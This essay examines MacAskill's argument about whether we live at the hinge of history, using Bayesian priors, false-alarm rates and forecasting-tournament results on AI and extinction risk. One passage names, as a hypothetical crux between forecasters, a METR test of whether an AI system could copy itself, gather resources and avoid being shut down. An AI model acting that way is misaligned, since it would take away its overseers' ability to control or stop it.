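To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose someone thinking about these questions has a 10% chance of reasoning badly, and bad reasoning makes an ordinary century seem pivotal one time in ten. The chance of being misled this way is about 1%. Suppose also that good reasoning makes a century seem pivotal only when it is. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the chance that the person reasons well and the century is pivotal is 0.0009%, so if the century seems pivotal, bad reasoning is about 1,100 times as likely to be the explanation. With Ord's prior of 5%, that chance rises to 4.5%, and good reasoning becomes the likelier explanation. The hinge hypothesis is therefore fishy only to someone who already gives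 it a low prior.

MacAskill has two main reasons to think that bad reasoning is common here. The first is salience, because people can see what is happening around them but are unfamiliar with the past and know nothing of future technologies and institutions. The second is motive. MacAskill admits that he and Parfit wanted the world to do much more to prevent extinction. People with this aim benefit if others think the risk is high, even if it is low, so they may exaggerate it without noticing. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill says he dislikes dismissing an argument outright because of possible bias, but he thinks the possibility of bias should make people cautious about moving far from their prior.

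### How often an ordinary century looks decisive

In the 2019 post, MacAskill also supposes that people living at the hinge of history would certainly see evidence of it, and that people in an ordinary century would see similar evidence about 1% of the time (the false-alarm rate). The Bayes factor is then 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The Bayes factor can't be greater than one divided by the false-alarm rate, however convincing the evidence seems.

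The 1% corresponds to one misleading century in the past 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this conservative and lists other times that might have seemed decisive:

- the lives of Moses, Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad
- the Reformation
- the age of European colonies
- the early industrial revolution
- the world wars, which ended with fascism defeated

If ten of the past hundred centuries would have looked decisive, the factor falls to 10 and the posterior to 1 in 10,000. But MacAskill says only that these times might have looked decisive to people "had they thought about it", so the list doesn't record what anyone believed.

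MacAskill's chapter quotes one person who believed his own time was uniquely pivotal. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, telling him "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warning that the rivals would otherwise form an alliance nobody could ever defeat. MacAskill offers this as an example of salience bias, but it illustrates the role of motive at least as well, since Li Si was trying to get a ruler to act. It is also doubtful as an example of a false alarm, because Qin did unify China in 221 BC, and the unification has mattered ever since, although the dynasty fell about 15 years later. Li Si exaggerated, but his claim was about control of China, not the fate of the species.

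A commenter on the 2019 post doubted that people in the past often thought their own time was special. The commenter had no statistics, but suggested that most people probably saw history as static or cyclical and were right that they could not change it. Another commenter replied that religious groups have often expected the world to be transformed, but that belief in continuing progress is new and appeared when progress became noticeable. On this view, the question is whether people expect AI to transform the world for the same reasons that religious sects expect an apocalypse, or for the kinds of reasons that lead scholars to other conclusions.

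The false-alarm rate therefore depends on what counts as an alarm. If any sect expecting the end of the world counts, almost every century has had one, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. If only arguments that use modern scientific methods count, the record covers only about four centuries. Even with no false alarms in that time, Laplace's rule would put the chance of one in the next century at 1 in 6, so the record alone would justify a factor of only about 6. MacAskill's 1% is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from history whether it is ten times too high or too low.

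### Fears about new technology

MacAskill also thinks people often overestimate the dangers of new technology. His examples are nuclear power, genetically modified crops, trains, bicycles, many modern drugs, and the manure from horse-drawn carts. People have also underestimated dangers, such as those of asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide. He calls his examples anecdotes and asks for a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact.

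Even a good count would need careful interpretation. Few people who feared the bicycle thought it would decide the future of humanity, so their mistake is weak evidence of how often people wrongly think they live at the hinge of history. A warning can also look false because people acted on it in time.

Some fears of much larger disasters were at least right about what would become possible. Commenters on the post pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons and then worked to make sure democracies got them before totalitarian states did. People in the early 20th century worried about plagues made as weapons, and in the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union used new biotechnology to make pathogens more destructive. Neither technology has caused an existential catastrophe, so these cases support the forecasts of what people would be able to build but not the claim that these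 technologies would determine humanity's future.

### People who thought their time was ordinary

Another commenter gave examples of what they saw as the opposite mistake. About 300 years ago, Isaac Newton argued that the many recent inventions were no sign of a special era. He thought they seemed remarkable only because humanity had a short past, and that comets regularly wiped out intelligent species. Some 1,800 years earlier, the Roman poet Lucretius had similarly explained the progress of Greece and Rome by saying that the world was young. The commenter argued that if progress keeps accelerating, each era can matter more than all the earlier ones.

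MacAskill replied that these cases would not raise his posterior. He is right about the arithmetic, because if only half of pivotal centuries look pivotal, the Bayes factor for a century that does look pivotal falls from 100 to 50. He added that if each generation has more influence than the last, that is a reason to save for later ones. But Newton and Lucretius also show that assuming they live in ordinary times can mislead people, which is a reason to be less sure of any prior that relies on that assumption.

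### Strong evidence in everyday life

In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu argues that people get evidence as strong as a factor of 11 million all the time. Suppose that one person in a million is called Mark Xu. If a stranger says "I'm Mark Xu", most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence has the same name. Their odds have gone from 1 in a million to 20 to 1, so his statement had a Bayes factor of 20 million. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is also very strong evidence, as is someone telling you that they can juggle.

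*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the post, gives a counterexample. If someone is asked whether he is evil and says no, his answer changes the odds by a factor of less than 2, because an evil person would also say no. The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how often people would make it if it were false.

People who give a false name rarely give "Mark Xu" in particular, because there are so many names to choose from. Similarly, if people who were wrong about which century is pivotal picked one at random from a million, they would pick this one only once in a million times, so a claim that this century is pivotal would be strong evidence that it is. But people who overestimate the importance of their own time because it is salient to them pick the present every time, so the claim is weaker evidence.

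Readers of Xu's post noticed the link with fishiness. One said they would have been suspicious if Xu had given his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Someone who wakes up on a bus should normally believe what they see, even though its exact details were extremely improbable beforehand. But if the other passengers look like dead American presidents, it is reasonable for them to doubt their senses.

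Marcello Herreshoff, another commenter, explained how false alarms limit certainty. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Then no licence can make you more than 99.9% sure of someone's name. Herreshoff thought that very strong evidence more often turns a far-fetched idea into a serious possibility than a serious possibility into near certainty. That helps the hinge hypothesis a little, because raising its probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 only makes it a serious possibility.

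Xu's examples show that a trial with a p-value of 0.05 is a low benchmark, since everyday observation often provides far stronger evidence. One reader of Xu's post concluded that it isn't crazy to reject a trillion-to-one argument from anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence, because of what we see in the world, but admitted that this might just be a way to justify a gut distrust of such arguments. Observation can already overcome long odds in this debate, since calendars, fossils and telescopes can convince us that we live very early in a possibly vast future, although a random draw makes that position extremely unlikely. These sources have very low false-alarm rates, but nobody has shown the same for arguments about who will control the distant future.

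### Does the low prior prove too much?

Ord objects that MacAskill's prior gives almost no probability to extinction or permanent lock-in next century. This is also a reply to the demand for such strong evidence, because a prior is wrong if it leads to conclusions nobody should accept. In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord called the result fishy and compared it to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, but he did not think the objection was decisive.

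The objection about extinction doesn't apply to MacAskill's revised argument, because that argument assumes a vast future. The objection about lock-in still applies, since a civilisation whose values were fixed this century could last for billions of years. Someone who accepts the uniform prior has to treat such a lock-in as extremely unlikely if people alive today could influence which values were fixed.

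Another commenter drew the odd conclusion that if the prior is so low and the evidence is always likely to be weak, even people who do live at the hinge of history should not believe it. That is also a problem for saving, because the people who inherit the fund will need to recognise the right time to spend it. MacAskill answered that he could imagine evidence that would make him very confident, and that what matters is the chance of such evidence appearing later. His prior therefore does not rule out the hinge hypothesis, but he did not describe the evidence he had in mind.

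The same commenter suggested spending heavily whenever the probability is unusually high, even if it is still low. If the prior for this decade is one in a million and the evidence raises it to 1%, it might be right to drop everything else, provided nobody expects it to be that high again for a thousand years. MacAskill found it hard to imagine putting the probability at 1% for this decade while being confident that it would be much lower in each of the next 99. He preferred that some people work on having an impact now while others prepare for a later hinge.

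Carl Shulman took the early dates of farming, the modern economy and the Moon landing as strong evidence against a uniform prior. If civilisation lasts for a billion years, such a prior gives each of them only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the first million years. MacAskill disagreed, arguing that these events count against his prior only if they are more important than anything still to come, which is the point in dispute. He is right that an early Moon landing doesn't show which century is most important. But Shulman's examples show that spreading major events evenly over a huge future would have produced very bad forecasts so far.

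A commenter on the post made a similar point with economic data. Output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude over human history, and the growth rate has risen by three or four. If the growth rate rose tenfold again, one century would contain about nine orders of magnitude of growth, more than all of history so far. The commenter thought it was a mistake to expect little from the next century just because a century is short. This argument extrapolates from a long trend, something MacAskill had said the arguments for the hinge hypothesis mostly failed to do. It gives stronger support to the claim that a great deal will change than to the claim that the change will be permanent.

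### Ways around the 11 million

In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin lists several ways to resist MacAskill's conclusion. Someone could decide that the evidence is strong enough to overcome the low prior, or divide their confidence among several priors. They could also make the weaker claim that AI will lock in a set of values, but only for a moderate time on a cosmic scale. In that case, people today need not be among the most influential who will ever live. Snodin suspects many people would find this version more plausible anyway.

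Snodin's most useful suggestion is that if money can't last for more than about 1,000 years, donors need to compare the present only with the next 1,000 years. Suppose that only one 20-year period in that time is the right one for spending. The prior probability that we are in it is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50, and a Bayes factor of just 5.4 raises it to 10%. He thinks donors should probably spend something now even without further evidence.

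MacAskill would object that a fund might last much longer and that the next few centuries may offer opportunities as good as today's. Both doubts about Snodin's assumptions are reasonable, but an ordinary amount of evidence could settle them. Most of the 11 million comes from comparing the present with times a donor may never be able to reach.

### Using each fact once

A forecaster should count each fact only once. Karnofsky's starting probability of 1 in 1,000 already reflects how early we live, so multiplying the odds by 100 for the same reason would wrongly raise the probability to 9%.

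A fact has the same effect whether it goes into the prior or the evidence, but putting it in the prior changes the false-alarm rate for the next argument. If the prior already includes fast growth, the next argument is useful only if it helps us distinguish a pivotal century from other fast-growing ones. Those other centuries probably look pivotal far more than 1% of the time, because fast growth is part of what makes a century look pivotal. If a third of them do, the fact that ours looks pivotal multiplies the odds by at most 3, rather than at most 100.

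Arguments that share a premise cause a similar problem. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, wrote in reply to Xu that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. Five independent arguments that each triple the odds would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 20%. If all five depend on the assumption that AI will soon transform the economy, and add almost nothing beyond it, the result may be closer to 0.3%.

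Sceptics can make this mistake too. Salience and wishful thinking helped produce past false alarms, so the historical record already reflects those biases. Someone who uses a 1% false-alarm rate from that record and then lowers the result again for bias has counted the bias twice.

### What MacAskill came to believe

In 2019, MacAskill raised his probability from 1 in 100,000 to between 0.1% and 1% because of general facts such as fast growth and our early position in history. That implies a Bayes factor of about 100 to 1,000, far above the 3 he used as a benchmark for the arguments about AI and extinction. Growth rates and dates are well documented, but the link between them and influence is as informal as the case for lock-in. So he moved much further on informal arguments than his comparison with a trial suggests. Snodin regrets that the later chapter gives no clear figures for either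 the prior or the posterior.

By 2022, some readers thought MacAskill had come to accept the hinge hypothesis. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes him as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave two main reasons for moving away from his earlier scepticism. He had been informally comparing forecasts based on broad trends with forecasts based on the details of each case, and thought the detailed ones had done better. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far stronger since he first made his argument. AI models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and there was good data on the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms.

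These reasons answer two of MacAskill's old complaints. If detailed reasoning has a good record, its false-alarm rate is lower than he had feared. The case for rapid change also now draws on data and trends. MacAskill had a new argument as well, which applies to a particular decade. Companies are increasing their spending on AI so fast that it is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress towards AGI and said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". In his 2020 chapter, he had objected that fast growth made the next few thousand years special, but not the present century in particular.

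The random draw still gives just as low a starting probability. Someone who started at 1 in 100 million would need evidence that multiplied the odds by 11 million to reach 10%. From MacAskill's 2019 range, however, multiplying the odds by a further 11 to 111 would be enough. His change of mind is therefore smaller than a move from 1 in 100 million to a serious possibility.

His other statements from 2025 are more guarded. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse saw "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. In August, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better …?*, he called it fairly likely that within our lifetimes people would develop ways to shape the very long-run future, such as institutions enforced by AGI. He was "not very confident" that this would happen, but thought it likely enough to make work on steering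 such developments very valuable.

In an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said he expected AI to take over essentially the whole economy eventually. He pointed out that a few people at AI companies now choose how these systems behave, and their choices could affect the character of superintelligent AI. That would give those people extraordinary influence, but it would not put everyone alive today among the million most influential people in history.

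## How forecasters using each method have fared

MacAskill said he changed his mind partly because forecasts based on the details of each case had a better record than forecasts based on broad trends. A proper test of this would assign each method to a separate group of forecasters. The closest thing to that is a 2022 tournament that brought together people known for using base rates well and specialists who knew the details of each danger. Some of its questions about AI now have answers.

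### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on short-range questions such as who will win a foreign election. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of the US intelligence tournament that Philip Tetlock's team took part in. The other participants were experts, mainly on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change.

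Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview the institute's research director about the method. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams from their own group and again in mixed teams. Finally, they read what other teams had written. They wrote more than five million words of explanation in total.

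The institute set aside money to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030, and it gave prizes for persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to pay participants, so for the long-range questions it rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

The main questions were about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

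| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural dangers such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Experts also thought catastrophe more likely, with medians of 12% for AI and 20% for any cause. The institute asked about pathogens only in a later survey, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In that survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is over 300 times higher, although it also covers catastrophes short of extinction and runs to 2120.

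The experts gave extinction from AI and from nuclear war seven or eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and similar dangers, which, unlike AI and nuclear war, have a long record to consult.

The experts, however, had volunteered for months of work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general.

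Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that they were right. Participants risked little embarrassment, since nobody would check the long-range forecasts for decades. Some participants had simpler explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. So the failure to persuade is only weak evidence that either side's arguments were bad.

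### Where the sceptics and the concerned part ways

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate between 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. The sceptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants worked for a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything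 the sceptics had said.

Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause their disagreement. They also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow it. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether METR had found this would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would have become about ten times as worried if METR had, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of it.

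The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

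That last question comes closer to measuring pivotality than any question about extinction, because it is nearly the same as Karnofsky's test for the most important century for humanity. Most of the concerned participants expected this century to meet that test, while most of the sceptics expected a later one to. The sceptics doubted that humanity's fate would be settled this century, but they did not think humanity was safe.

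Both sides also took an outside view, but they used different reference classes and reached opposite conclusions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived.

### Three-year forecasts and their outcomes

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

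| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A single surprise of this size would give a Bayes factor of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give a factor of about 65, but this would be valid only if the four results were independent.

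The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both. Across all the questions, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

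Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the average participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, their success is some evidence against the view that careful study of the details reliably improves a forecast.

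### Newer forecasts against the AI of 2026

Forecasts made a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was right or nearly right on four of five tests of AI ability. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Many respondents had stressed how hard the test was rather than extending the existing trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public interest in AI. One participant, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, was a little too optimistic about the tests and far too pessimistic about revenue.

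Since June 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of leading AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

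The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

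Some forecasts are harder to score. In the survey that ended on 10 June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models.

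Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Both groups give an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This is four times Davidson's 20%, though his definition of AGI was stricter. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

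### The optimists of 1956 to 1973

The best-known mistakes about AI were in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. The British government asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and his 1973 report was so critical that AI research in Britain lost much of its funding.

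How typical these predictions were is disputed. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy agrees that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973 but thinks later writers have exaggerated the hype. The famous quotations come from a few prominent people. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, nearly all of those who answered thought a machine with adult human intelligence was at least 20 years away, and many chose 50 years or more. Those longer forecasts pointed to 2022 or later, so ordinary researchers may turn out to have been much more accurate than the prominent ones.

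In the 2022 tournament, sceptics argued that advanced AI would come later because past forecasts of it had a poor record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI arguments. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. The tournament's forecasts were already too low, so lowering them further because of the failures of the 1960s would have made them less accurate.

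### The outside view or the reference class

Superforecasters rely on the outside view, and they underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. A poor choice of reference class explains their larger errors better than a fault in the outside view itself. Most quantities that people track from year to year change slowly, but AI test scores have changed quickly since 2020. Extending the trend in those scores is also an outside view, and it would have made the forecasts more accurate. The forecasters who were wrong about Cybench made an inside-view mistake by setting aside the trend because the test was difficult.

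"New technology disappoints its enthusiasts" has the same weakness. It would have improved the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture but worsened those for AI. Choosing between these reference classes therefore requires some inside-view knowledge of the technology, for example that companies can keep buying more computing power.

On this evidence, MacAskill's claim is about half right. Experts, who knew the details, did better on AI and worse on green technology. Forecasts based on past trends in the quantity being forecast did well on both short-range tests, while those based on broad generalisations about the pace of change did badly on AI. This evidence doesn't test the later steps in the arguments of Ord, Carlsmith or Karnofsky, which concern what happens after AI surpasses people.

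Those later steps account for much of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it.

### Danger and importance on the panel

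The newest panel forecasts keep questions about danger separate from questions about importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
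| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. This figure can't simply be combined with a probability of rapid progress from the same panel. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but it corrected its wording because the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030.

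Older surveys of AI researchers are even harder to compare. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of how likely such an outcome is. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress described here.

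The panel forecast AI's importance on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. The combined 35% is far higher than the panel's estimates of catastrophe. Some of the change they expect would be good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year jump in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly.

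Even a level 10 technology would not confirm the hinge hypothesis, because it could change the world as much as the rise of humans did and still leave later centuries free to change it again. The panel's question about democracy is more relevant to value lock-in. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But the question did not cover whether those regimes would last.

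### From three years to eighty

The institute compared forecasters' short-range accuracy, measured on the 38 questions it could score, with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero. If accurate forecasters had tended to agree about extinction, their record would have been a reason to trust them, but the institute found no such pattern.

Short tests reveal so little because small errors grow. Suppose one forecaster thinks a quantity doubles every 12 months and another thinks it doubles every 14. After three years their forecasts differ by about a third, which is easy to mistake for noise. After 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100, they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. No real trend would continue for that long, so a forecaster also has to predict when it will stop, and a three-year record doesn't help with that.

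In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that accuracy may fall quickly as forecasts extend further into the future. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who update well over short periods and whose warnings arrive in time for governments to act. They think even information about only the next one to five years could save a great many lives. Such information would help with a danger that gives some warning, but it can't show whether the 21st century matters more than the 25th.

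Better forecasters may not solve the problem either, because both humans and AI systems have shown their skill on questions that someone could soon check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median superforecaster on its test. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another platform.

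People also struggle to express very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has shown how much less. Even a tenfold error would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI.

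### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

A forecast of extinction has an obvious problem, which is that nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Survival can be scored, but it carries very little information. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 94%. If humanity does survive, the Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters will be

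0.99 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.05

Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 58 independent periods of the same length, or some 4,500 years. The catastrophe questions are slightly better tests, because people could observe either outcome. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by a factor of 1.14, and if one does, it will favor the experts by a factor of 2.2.

The tournament instead rewarded people for predicting other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on short-range questions with about 1,500 members of the public. A third of them had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being right, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unrewarded group.

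In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. This would be good evidence for low estimates if people who predict opinions well also predicted the distant future well. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. If they share a mistake about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it.
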